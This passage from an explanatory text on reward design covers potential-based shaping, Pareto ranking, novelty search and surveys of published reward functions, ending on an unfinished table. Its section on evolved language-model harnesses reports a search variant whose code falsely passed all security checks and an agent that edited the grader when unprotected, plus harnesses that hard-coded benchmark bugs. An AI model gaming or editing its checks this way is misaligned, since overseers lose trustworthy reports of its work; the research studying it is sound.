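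A bonus outside the form can still be harmless in a particular task. In the example above, a bonus of 0.1 per step closer would make stepping back and forth worth 5.0 and walking to the goal worth 10.1. But the designer can't tell that 0.1 is safe and 1 isn't without knowing what the goal is worth and how strongly the agent discounts future reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call the converse partial because it relies on an assumption about how the world moves from state to state. They also trace related results back to Porteus in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies in a given task unchanged.

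### Why evolution gains nothing from it

Potential-based shaping is safe because its terms cancel over an episode, but the same cancellation makes it useless to many evolutionary algorithms. Reinforcement learners benefit from shaping because they learn from single steps. If an evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate by its discounted return, shaping changes the score by −Φ(s₀) for every candidate that starts in the same state. Failed candidates that tied at zero before shaping still tie afterwards, so the bootstrap problem remains.

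Evolutionary designers need another way to keep a proxy from outweighing the true objective. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) evolved a simulated soccer team and ranked the parts of its score so that each part outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point, kicking it in hundredths, and goals in whole points, while a win was worth 30 points more than a loss. Credit for kicking was capped, so no amount of it could make up for a missed goal.

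The small parts of the objective gave teams that couldn't yet score something to improve on, and these parts hardly mattered once a team learned to score. Each team also had to do well enough against an empty field before it met harder opponents. The evolved players won one game, lost one and drew one at the 1998 RoboCup competition. The method is not potential-based, because two teams with equal results can still differ in fitness because of kicking. Andre and Teller accepted that small distortion to guide the search.

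### How a safe potential can slow learning

The theorem concerns the best policies, which a learner may take a long time to find. Many reinforcement learners keep Q-values, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values in every state s. Given the same experiences, both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if, as in most methods, those probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state.

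A potential acts as a first guess about how good each state is. A perfect guess is the return the best policy would earn from that state. With that potential, the best policy's shaped return is zero from every state, and the learner only needs to avoid moves with a negative shaped reward.

Potential-based shaping can fail even when the potential is a perfect guess of each state's value. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) demonstrates this on a 25 by 25 grid. With initial Q-values of −1, any wrong move the learner tried looked better than the moves it hadn't tried, so it repeated the mistake. With initial Q-values of 1, every move it tried looked worse than the untried ones, so it had to try them all. Neither version settled on a good route within 100,000 steps. Initial Q-values of 0 worked quickly, though the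 learner took much longer to become reliable.

Initial values are hard to reset when a neural network produces them, so Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential, which has the same effect on steps that don't end the episode. The constant can't apply to final states, because their potential must stay at zero. Early in training, it may therefore draw the agent toward all final states or push it away from all of them, including the goal.

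A smooth potential can also penalize small improvements. If the potentials are positive, discounting the new potential by γ can subtract more than the improvement added. With γ at 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, any gain smaller than about 0.005 produces a negative shaping reward, so an agent that moves in tiny steps may be penalized for going the right way.

Designers also have to watch the size of the potential near the goal, because the final step subtracts all of it. If the goal's reward is 1 and the potential next to it is 1.5, the step into the goal earns −0.5. Reaching the goal is still the best policy, but an agent early in training receives only a penalty for it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* avoids this by capping the potential at 0.9 when the goal's reward is 1. The method learns the potential from a small model's comparisons of images,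 and mistakes in those comparisons should slow training without changing which policy is best.

### Extensions and their gaps

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change during training. The sum still cancels if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one that was added when it arrived, even if the designer has since revised it. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't extend to this case, so the shaping is no longer equivalent to a different starting guess. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys methods that revise the reward during training, and lists as unresolved how quickly a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

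Wiewiora and colleagues also let the potential depend on the action, which suits advice such as "in this square, go right". The shift is then −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the learner must add the potential back before comparing actions to recover the best policy.

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to turn any advice into a potential of this kind, learning the potential alongside the policy. They argued that the learner needn't add anything back if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the learner must add back the current potential, which moves away from zero during training. Without this correction, bad advice can permanently leave the agent with a worse policy. The original tests used only good advice, so they did not reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues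 corrected the method, but the corrected version no longer learned faster from good advice. They suggest letting the advice influence the agent's choices directly and fading it out during training. The agent then ends up with the original reward alone, though it needs enough training time left to unlearn anything bad it learned from the advice.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the fading method and two other safe methods in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. None of the three did better than the plain bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

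Two of the methods give the agent a bonus and subtract it later in the episode. They may fail in long games partly because the penalty that cancels the bonus has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000, which is hard for any network to learn from.

Forbes and colleagues' own method changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter the agent's choice, and it beat the plain bonus. It allows safe rewards that no potential can produce, so a method that uses knowledge of the task can be safe without being potential-based. In practice that knowledge comes from the agent's own estimates of its future rewards. The exact proof assumes these estimates are correct, which they aren't early in training.

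### Testing two potentials beside lava

The standard potential in navigation is the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores walls. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared it with the length of the shortest path around obstacles. They published their conditions, measures and statistical tests before starting. They did 160 training runs, 10 for each combination of task, reward and view size tested. Ten of these runs were a follow-up chosen after seeing the first results.

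The agent had no memory and moved around a 9 by 9 grid. It saw only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 patch at a time. A barrier with a single gap crossed the map, a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed every episode, and the reward for reaching the goal was slightly less than 1, depending on how long the agent took. Both potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal.

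A third reward used the same straight-line distance as a naive bonus, which rewarded every move closer and did not penalize moving away. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, so a faster learner scores higher.

| Task | View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
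| Lava | 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall | 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall | 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned either task. This is the to-and-fro example occurring in a real learner. Going back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever yields a total of up to about 2.0. The reward for reaching the goal is less than 1, and the bonuses along a direct route add only about 1 more.

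On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat both no shaping and the straight-line potential at both view sizes. The evidence that it beat no shaping is thin for the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and stronger for the smaller one (p = 0.007). The unshaped agent struggled to find the gap, and 88 per cent of its timed-out episodes ended without crossing the line. A shortest path runs through the gap, while a straight line usually runs into the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a similar result from drone flights by Zhang, Lei and colleagues. At 9 metres per second, drones trained on straight-line distance never succeeded, while those trained on shortest-path distance succeeded 43.75 per cent of the time, although the reward was not in exact potential form.

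The agent also died more often with the straight-line potential. During the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, 53 per cent of episodes with that potential ended in lava, compared with 29 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 23 per cent without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58, 43 and 19 per cent. These comparisons were exploratory, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the increase from the formula.

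Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be zero. Everywhere else the potential is negative, so shaping rewards falling into lava as if the agent had reached the best state on the map. Halfway to the goal in a straight line, a step into lava earns +0.5 from shaping, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding earn the same total from shaping, as the theorem requires, and only the goal's own reward makes success better. An agent that has rarely reached the goal hasn't yet learned about that reward. The theorem doesn't cover what happens during training, so it doesn't rule out the extra deaths. They are harmless in a simulator but would matter to a team training a real robot.

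On the wall task, the agent with the smaller view did worse with either potential than with no shaping. The drop for the straight-line potential was clear (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had an even lower average, although most of its runs did well. Three of its ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned, which happened in none of the unshaped runs.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still, which also appears in the worked example, caused the failures. There, an agent 5 steps from its goal earns 0.05 for each step it stays still. With discounting, this reward can never add up to more than 5, but without discounting it reaches 10 after 200 steps, and reinforcement learners often work with short or rescaled sums of rewards. In the three failed runs, episodes that timed out had collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the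 goal.

To test the idea, they added 1 to the potential everywhere except in final states, so that standing still brought a slight penalty. Two of the ten new runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often, so the small reward can't be the whole cause. The full cause is still unknown. One untested possibility is that an agent with such a narrow view can't predict rewards that depend on its position on a map it doesn't see.

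The experiment used one learning algorithm with default settings on two small tasks. The shortest-path potential also needs the full map, and a designer who has one could often plan the route without learning. Still, the results ranged from a large gain to complete failure, even though every potential satisfied the theorem apart from a small error at the time limit.

### What shaping leaves as it was

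Under the theorem, if the original reward ranks a bad policy first, the shaped reward does too. For example, adding a good potential to the CoastRunners game score would help the boat find its lagoon sooner. Müller and Kudenko note that in tasks with a goal state, the incentive to finish there has to come from the original reward, because shaping can't create it. Potential-based shaping helps with sparse rewards, and works best when the designer can recognise success but the learner can't find it.

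Many shaping rewards in use lack the theorem's guarantee. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, observe that most shaping consists of rule-of-thumb bonuses, such as +0.2 for picking up a key, and that the rewards language models write carry no guarantee either. If the agent can drop the key and pick it up again, it can collect the bonus repeatedly. Giving the bonus only once prevents this but can still change the best policy. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent can walk to the goal in 10 steps through an open door. That route is worth 0.90. A 30-step route that picks up an unneeded key at step 15 is worth 0.74 for the goal plus 0.17 for the key, or 0.91, so the best policy takes the longer route.

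Rewriting such a bonus as a potential would remove the detour, but some terms that people call shaping are meant to change the best policy. The simulated fighter aircraft described earlier lost points for flying too low or earned them for altitude, partly to keep them from crashing. In potential form, those terms would cancel over each flight, and an aircraft that won while flying close to the ground would score as well as one that won from a safe height. A designer who wants safe flying for its own sake has to include it in the objective and decide how much it is worth relative to winning.

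## Several objectives instead of one, and search without an objective

Designers usually handle a trade-off, such as the one between winning and flying safely, by giving each goal a weight and adding the weighted results into one score. Some options can never score highest this way, whatever the weights.

### What a weighted sum hides

Suppose a delivery robot can follow three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. The first is fast and reckless, the second is so cautious that it hardly delivers anything, and the third is a compromise. Adding the scores with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety gives totals of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one weight is 0.5 or more, so the better of the two extreme policies always totals at least 5. A designer who tried every value of w would therefore never select the compromise.

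One reply is that nobody should want the compromise. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip, and follows the first policy on heads and the second on tails, averages 5 for speed and 5 for safety, which beats the compromise on both. This answers the objection if the average is what matters, as is probably true of fuel consumption, but not if each trip matters. Half of the robot's trips are reckless, and its careful trips don't make up for running someone over on a reckless one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make a similar point about a single reward: someone may sensibly prefer a reliable 5 to a 50 per cent chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5.

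A designer who cares about each trip could score it by the lower of its two marks. The two extremes and the coin-tosser would then score 0, and the compromise 4. Multiplying the terms, as in the Khepera function, also gives both extremes zero. Each trip still gets a single score, so the trouble here comes from adding the objectives. Evolutionary algorithms can use such a score because they evaluate a whole life at once, whereas a reinforcement learner adds up rewards step by step. To maximise the lower of two totals, it would have to keep track of how much of each it had collected, because the best next action depends on which total is behind.

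### Ranking without weights

The main alternative is to keep the objectives separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. All three of the robot's policies are on it, since none dominates another on speed and safety.

NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, is the best-known evolutionary algorithm that ranks candidates this way. In the example below, four parents and their four children compete for the four places in the next generation.

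| Candidate | Speed | Safety | Front | Crowding distance | Survives | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | infinite | yes | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1 | infinite | yes | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 | yes | 8 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | yes | 9 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | no | 10 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 2 | – | no | 6 |
| G | 8 | 1 | 2 | – | no | 9 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | no | 4 |

The algorithm first finds the candidates that no other candidate dominates, A to E, which form front 1. It sets them aside and repeats the process on the rest. F and G form front 2, and H, which F dominates, forms front 3. The algorithm fills the four places from the lowest-numbered front first, but front 1 has five members.

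To choose among them, the algorithm measures how isolated each one is. It sorts the front by speed, then takes the gap between each candidate's two neighbours on each objective as a share of that objective's range. The sum of these shares is the candidate's crowding distance. C lies between B and D, which are 6 apart on speed and 7 apart on safety. Both objectives have a range of 10, so C's crowding distance is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The algorithm automatically keeps the candidates at the two ends. It drops E, which has the smallest crowding distance because its neighbours, D and A, are close to it.

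To breed the survivors, the algorithm repeatedly draws two at random and picks as a parent the one from the better front, or the more isolated one if both are from the same front. It then recombines and mutates the parents to make four children. Selecting by the sum of the two scores would have kept A, B, E and either D or G, and lost the compromise C.

Pareto ranking becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. If two candidates have random, independent scores on two objectives, the chance that neither dominates the other is 50 per cent. With five objectives the chance is 94 per cent, and with ten it is 99.8 per cent. Nearly every candidate is then on the Pareto front, so the ranking does little to distinguish between them for selection.

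### Hard constraints

A designer can also set a minimum for one objective and maximise the other, for example by asking for as much speed as possible with a safety score of at least 4. A minimum is often easier to state than a weight, because an engineer or a regulator may know what level of safety is acceptable without knowing how much speed a point of safety is worth.

If the safety limit applies to every trip, the robot should follow the compromise policy, which has a speed of 4. If it applies only to the average, the best choice is to be reckless on 60 per cent of trips and timid on 40 per cent, which gives an average speed of 6 and meets the constraint with an average safety of exactly 4. No fixed weights make this mixture the only best policy. At equal weights it ties with both extremes, and at any other weights one extreme scores higher. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement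 Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) states that, in general, a constrained goal may have only a randomised best policy, while an ordinary reward always has a best policy that needs no randomness.

A constraint gives a search no direction if every early candidate violates it. One common rule compares two violators by how close they come to the limit, and two acceptable candidates only on the other objective. This guides the early search but doesn't reward doing better than the limit requires. A robot with a safety score of 4.1 beats one with 9.9 if both meet the limit and the first is slightly faster.

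### Three robot experiments

Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared a single score with separate objectives on three simulated robot tasks. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm 20 times per condition, changing only how it scored and selected candidates. With separate objectives, selection favoured candidates that enlarged the region of scores that the population dominated, which differs from NSGA-II's method.

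The first task recreated the looping corridor from Floreano and Mondada's Khepera experiment. One objective rewarded fast, straight driving and the other rewarded distance from obstacles. When the two were multiplied at every step, as in the original approach, every run produced a robot that rotated quickly on the spot when it met a wall, always in the same direction. This was fast because the robot never had to work out which way the corridor turned, but it got stuck in part of the loop. None covered as much as 20 per cent of the maze. The Khepera robots had driven smooth laps under nearly the same formula, so a loop-shaped corridor doesn't always make up for a missing exploration term.

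Results from weighted sums depended heavily on the weight. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.5 on driving, evolution found reasonable trade-offs between the two objectives. With 0.2, it mainly produced robots that stayed away from walls and did little else. With 0.6 or 0.8, it mainly produced robots that drove fast and didn't avoid obstacles.

Separate objectives produced all of these behaviours, along with robots that followed the wall at a steady distance. The wall-followers were slower but explored the maze well, and evolution with weighted sums only occasionally found them. Trianni and López-Ibáñez identified them by measuring how much of the maze each finished robot had visited. This coverage was not one of the objectives because they used only what a real robot could measure, and a real robot doesn't know its position. They could have added coverage as an objective in a simulator, which would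 have been a useful comparison. A designer who wanted only the highest score on the original formula would have gained nothing from the separate objectives.

In the second task, flocking, ten robots had to travel as far as possible while staying together. Nobody has a formula for good flocking, so distance travelled and closeness were both proxies. When Trianni and López-Ibáñez added them with equal weights, evolution usually did worse than with separate objectives. The reason was a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse. Robots that huddle and never move get the maximum score for closeness. With equal weights and illustrative scores, a motionless huddle gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A group that has just begun to move and has spread out a little might get 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, so selection discards it. Pareto ranking keeps it, because the huddle doesn't beat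 it on movement. Even when movement had 80 per cent of the weight, some weighted runs ended in a huddle.

The third task had a severe bootstrap problem. Six robots had to switch off 18 lights scattered around an arena, and a light went off only when enough robots were within 25 cm of it at the same time. The score was the share of lights switched off. When a light needed two robots, many runs scored zero for generations, but eventually some robots cooperated by chance and evolution improved on that. When a light needed three, only a minority of runs ever started to improve.

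Trianni and López-Ibáñez then added a second objective, the average share of lights that each robot visited. With three robots per light, every run found a good solution. With two, the second objective made no real difference. It would have been a poor goal by itself, since a robot that hurries from light to light never waits for a partner. The designer picks the final controller only by the number of lights switched off, so the second objective can guide the search without affecting the final choice, whereas potential-based shaping does not guide an evolutionary search.

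*Beyond black-box optimization*, a review by Stéphane Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, calls such additions process helpers and distinguishes them from goal refiners, which change what counts as a good solution. The distinction can be unclear in practice. For example, the two flocking proxies guide the search, but they are also its only definition of success.

### Splitting one objective into two

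In 2001 Joshua Knowles, Richard Watson and David Corne showed that a problem with one clear objective can become easier when that objective is split into several, which they called multi-objectivisation. One of their test problems scores strings of zeros and ones by their blocks of identical characters. In a four-character version, each character earns 1 point, each half whose two characters match earns 2, and a string of four identical characters earns another 4. They split this score into two objectives, one for blocks of zeros and one for blocks of ones.

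| String | Blocks of zeros | Blocks of ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0001 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0000 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A search that changes one character at a time and compares only totals can't leave 0011, because any such change lowers the total to 6. With two objectives, 0001 is better than 0011 on zeros but worse on the other objective, so neither dominates and the search can keep both. One more change to 0001 gives 0000, which has the highest possible total.

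They also tried small instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They chose two cities and used the length of the route from the first to the second as one objective and the length of the route back as the other. The two lengths add up to the length of the whole trip, so the split doesn't change the goal. Splitting helped in some cases but not all. It works when the intermediate solutions score well on one of the objectives, but an unlucky split may only give the search more candidates to keep track of.

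### Rewarding novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the goal from the score. Their method, novelty search, rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. In a 2011 paper, they tested it on a simulated robot navigating mazes. The usual score was the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the exit. The mazes were deceptive because they had dead ends near the exit.

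Novelty search recorded only where each robot stopped. A robot's score was the average distance from its stopping point to the 15 nearest stopping points of other robots, drawn from both the current population and an archive of earlier robots whose stopping points had been novel when they were tested. The first robot to stop in a dead end scored well. Once several had stopped there, later robots that did the same scored poorly, and selection favoured robots that stopped elsewhere.

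In the harder of the two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and random selection in 4 of 40, so the distance score gave no advantage. In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 using the distance score. Novelty search also evolved simulated two-legged walkers that travelled further on average than walkers selected for distance travelled.

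These are large differences, but the designers still used what they knew about the goal. They described a robot's behaviour by its stopping point, which is what matters in a maze, and stopped the search when a robot reached the exit. If they had recorded the robot's average wheel speed instead, the search would have collected many ways of driving, but nothing would have made it likely to find the exit.

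The maze's outer walls also helped, because they limited the number of places a robot could stop. When Lehman and Stanley opened one of these walls, a robot could earn novelty by wandering into empty space, and nearly every run failed. Search using the distance score failed as well. A more detailed description of behaviour can have the same effect as an open wall. A maze with 400 squares has only 400 stopping points, but if the description lists the robot's square at ten different moments, there can be up to 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, descriptions. A search with 250,000 trials could keep finding new ones without making progress through the maze.

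Mouret and Doncieux kept the task score and added a second objective that rewards behaving differently from the rest of the population. This keeps in the population both the robot closest to the exit and a robot that heads away from it into an unvisited corridor. In 2012 they compared several ways of encouraging varied behaviour on three robot tasks, with two ways of encoding the controllers. Encouraging variety helped on every task, and the methods that treated variety as a separate objective did best. A general comparison of the robots' recorded sensor and motor signals worked at least as well as measures designed for each task, which helps designers who don't know which aspects of behaviour will matter.

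A search can still exploit the measure of novelty, as the Pokemon agent did with moving water and flowers. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, found a similar weakness when they measured variety among 137 programs that language models had evolved. Their measure combined, among other things, differences in the programs' code and in the accompanying descriptions of changes. A model could raise it by rewording code at random. Among the 31 programs with test scores, the difference between two programs' code had almost no correlation (0.03) with the difference between their scores. The researchers therefore used the measure only to examine the results afterwards, and used separate objectives to keep the population varied.

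### Security as a separate objective

Yu and colleagues evolved harnesses. A harness is the set of tools, instructions and working steps around a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a similar part of an agent, but it optimizes a single score, while Yu and colleagues wanted agents whose code both works and is secure. By default, the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did the coding tasks and proposed changes to the harness.

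The tasks came from SecRepoBench, in which an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The code counts as working if it passes the project's tests and as secure if it blocks a known attack. The search used 30 tasks and left out 60 others, 30 involving the same types of crash and 30 involving different types.

Harmony Harness scores each candidate under several sets of weights and keeps the best candidate for each set. For each objective, it multiplies the candidate's shortfall from the best value so far by the objective's weight. The candidate's score is the largest of these weighted shortfalls, so lower is better. With equal weights, each of the delivery robot's extreme policies scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the compromise scores 0.5 × 6 = 3 and wins. This method, called Tchebycheff scoring, can pick options that no weighted sum would.

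The table gives percentages of tasks, averaged over three runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a reward that combined the two objectives.

| Harness | Secure, search tasks | Working and secure, search tasks | Working and secure, unseen tasks, same crash types | Working and secure, unseen tasks, different crash types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evolution | 56.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one combined reward | 76.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
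| Harmony Harness | 93.3 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20 points in security on the search tasks and none on the tasks with different crash types. Some of its harnesses hard-coded the search tasks' bugs. One of them treated every task as the same kind of out-of-bounds read, which was right often enough to pass selection. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and kept 20 of them on the tasks with different crash types.

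Separate objectives account for only part of this advantage. Harmony Harness also edits general and benchmark-specific parts separately, and plans a different workflow for each task. Yu and colleagues gave these features to searches that combined the objectives in other ways. On the search tasks, the full Harmony Harness produced working and secure code 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent for a weighted sum and 60.0 per cent for a hard constraint. Its lead over the weighted sum is two tasks out of 30, though on security alone it is six tasks. Without the extra features, Tchebycheff scoring reached only 63.3 per cent. The hard constraint raised security by only 3.3 points over no evolution, as expected from a rule that stops rewarding security at the limit.

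In one variant of the search, the model could read the grader's raw error messages when proposing changes, and the search accepted any new harness that did not lower the share of working programs. This variant reported that every program worked and every attack failed on the 30 search tasks. When Yu and colleagues inspected the agent's work, they found that the code was not secure. The search had produced a harness that satisfied the checks on those tasks. The agent had not edited the grader, because the scoring files were protected and the network was switched off. In a separate test without these protections, it did edit the grader.

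A second objective would not necessarily have caught this, because the false result also had a perfect security score. Harmony Harness also accepts candidates by their scores on the search tasks, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule needs checking elsewhere. The better evidence for their method is its results of 86.7 and 66.7 per cent on tasks the search never used. Separate objectives keep a search from giving up security for functionality unnoticed, but only new tasks can show whether the security score still measures security.

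### Whether one reward can be enough

Researchers also disagree on theoretical grounds about whether to use one score or several. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They defined reward as a single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of objectives.

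In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a weighted combination can miss some of the best compromises, like the robot's third policy, and can't express an absolute priority, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker. They argued that animals balance hunger, thirst and pain without a fixed exchange rate. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, and can explain which trade-off it made. The engineers who train a self-driving car, for example, are often not the people who should decide how much risk to accept for a shorter journey.

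The argument from animals is the weakest of these. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* also favours several objectives, but it concedes that changing priorities can be part of the state, so a single reward function can give more reward for food when the animal is hungry. The arguments about priorities and compromises need a more formal answer, which several papers have since provided.

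Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a single reward can represent a goal exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five conditions. One of them, independence, requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to one between Y and Z. Requiring a minimum average safety violates this condition. If the minimum is 4, the robot's designer prefers the compromise policy, with (speed, safety) scores of (4, 4), to the reckless policy (10, 0), which falls below the minimum. Mixing each half and half with the timid policy (0, 10) gives (2, 7) for the compromise and (5, 5) for the reckless policy. Both mixtures meet the minimum and the second is faster, so the preference reverses.

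Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several objectives only if that goal is a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out maximising the worst objective, strict priorities and minimum levels. A single reward may still produce the right final behaviour, since they also show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is the best policy under some reward, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do. But a designer who could write that reward would already know the behaviour and wouldn't need a search. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important because learners seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

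*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no single reward can express some goals, even when there is only one objective, and gives an efficient method for checking whether a particular goal can be expressed. Suppose a robot passes two forks and must go left at one and right at the other, but either fork can be the left turn. The reward for each turn can depend only on the fork and the direction taken there. Left-left and right-right together collect the same four rewards as left-right and right-left together, so if both correct routes earn the maximum total, both wrong routes do too. A single reward works if the robot remembers its first turn, because the reward for the second turn can then depend on the first.

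*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a designer who regards any chance of a disaster, however small, as worse than every safe outcome. No finite penalty can express this strict priority. If the penalty is 1,000,000 points, an agent will still accept a risk of just under one in a million to gain one point. The paper shows that the designer needs a reward in two parts, where the second part only decides between options that tie on the first.

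*VSPO* (2026) proves that, with a finite list of options, a large enough weight on the first priority always selects the option that is best on that priority, with ties broken by the second. With the delivery robot's three policies, any weight on safety above 1 per point of speed selects the timid policy. But in the disaster example, risks can be arbitrarily small, so no weight is large enough for all of them.

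Vamplew and colleagues are right that one reward per step can't represent every reasonable goal, but a designer can often get around this by adding memory to the state, scoring whole episodes, or using a large weight when there are only a few options. Their argument that people should be able to see and change the trade-off between objectives doesn't depend on any of the theorems.

### What is missing from the front

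A Pareto front covers only the objectives the designer lists. Suppose the delivery robot divides ten units of effort between speed, safety and care of its battery, but the designer lists only speed and safety. If a policy spends any effort on the battery, another policy dominates it by putting that effort into speed and staying just as safe. Every policy on the front therefore neglects the battery completely, so choosing a different point can't fix this. The same neglect occurs when a single proxy score leaves the battery out.

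The variety on a Pareto front sometimes makes up for a missing objective. Exploration wasn't an objective in Trianni and López-Ibáñez's maze, but some robots on the front explored well, and the designers could pick them out. This worked because exploring didn't conflict with both objectives, and because someone measured it at the end.

Someone also has to choose one solution from the set. Trianni and López-Ibáñez dismiss as feeble the objection that this choice is arbitrary, because the designer picks from a short list of finished controllers with known trade-offs. Comparing two existing robots is certainly easier than guessing how a weight of 0.5 will differ from 0.6. But the list gets longer with every objective, and a search that runs unattended needs a rule for choosing. Yu and colleagues scored each harness on functionality and security, and chose the one whose lower score was highest.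 That rule combines the two objectives into a single score again, and it treats a percentage point of working code as equal to a percentage point of secure code.

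## Surveys and trials of the people and models who write objectives

Every method described so far requires someone to choose the terms, the weights or the final solution. Researchers have studied how well people do this by reading the objective functions that specialists publish and by asking specialists to write new ones. More recently, they have also given the task to language models.

### How much the designer already knows

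Nelson and colleagues sorted the fitness functions of evolutionary robotics into seven classes by how much the designer must know about the solution in advance. The examples below are theirs or follow their definitions.

| Class | Prior knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Points for copying a person's recorded steering |
| Behavioural | High | Points for turning when the front sensors detect something close |
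| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Points for avoiding walls at first, and later for finding objects as well |
| Tailored | Moderate | Points for reaching a light, plus points for facing it |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The same score throughout, in arenas that get harder |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | A predator robot scores by catching prey robots that are also evolving |
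| Aggregate | Very low | The number of objects in the nest at the end |

A behavioural function measures how the robot acts, and an aggregate function measures only what it achieves. The Khepera function was behavioural because all three of its terms described the robot's driving. The robot that earned points only for time under a lit lamp had an aggregate function.

Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common, and designers arrived at them by trial and error. These functions ease the bootstrap problem, but evolution then mostly refines the designer's strategy. Nelson and colleagues also describe scores levelling off in later generations as a sign that a function has reached its limit and can no longer distinguish between candidates.

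The most complex behaviours that anyone had evolved by then combined three or four simple skills. Nelson and colleagues cite four papers at this level, three of which used functions that included little prior knowledge. Many studies of easier tasks, such as avoiding obstacles, used elaborate functions that nearly specified the solution. They therefore think that complex behaviour will need some form of aggregate scoring. They suggest using a tailored function until the robots can occasionally succeed, then switching to competitive fitness, as the capture-the-flag experiment did. Four papers are weak evidence for this, especially as failed attempts probably went unpublished.

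### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they had to write to the researchers responsible for the other nine. They then applied eight checks to the reward functions. Failing any of the first four identifies a fault in the function, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

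| Check | The problem it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
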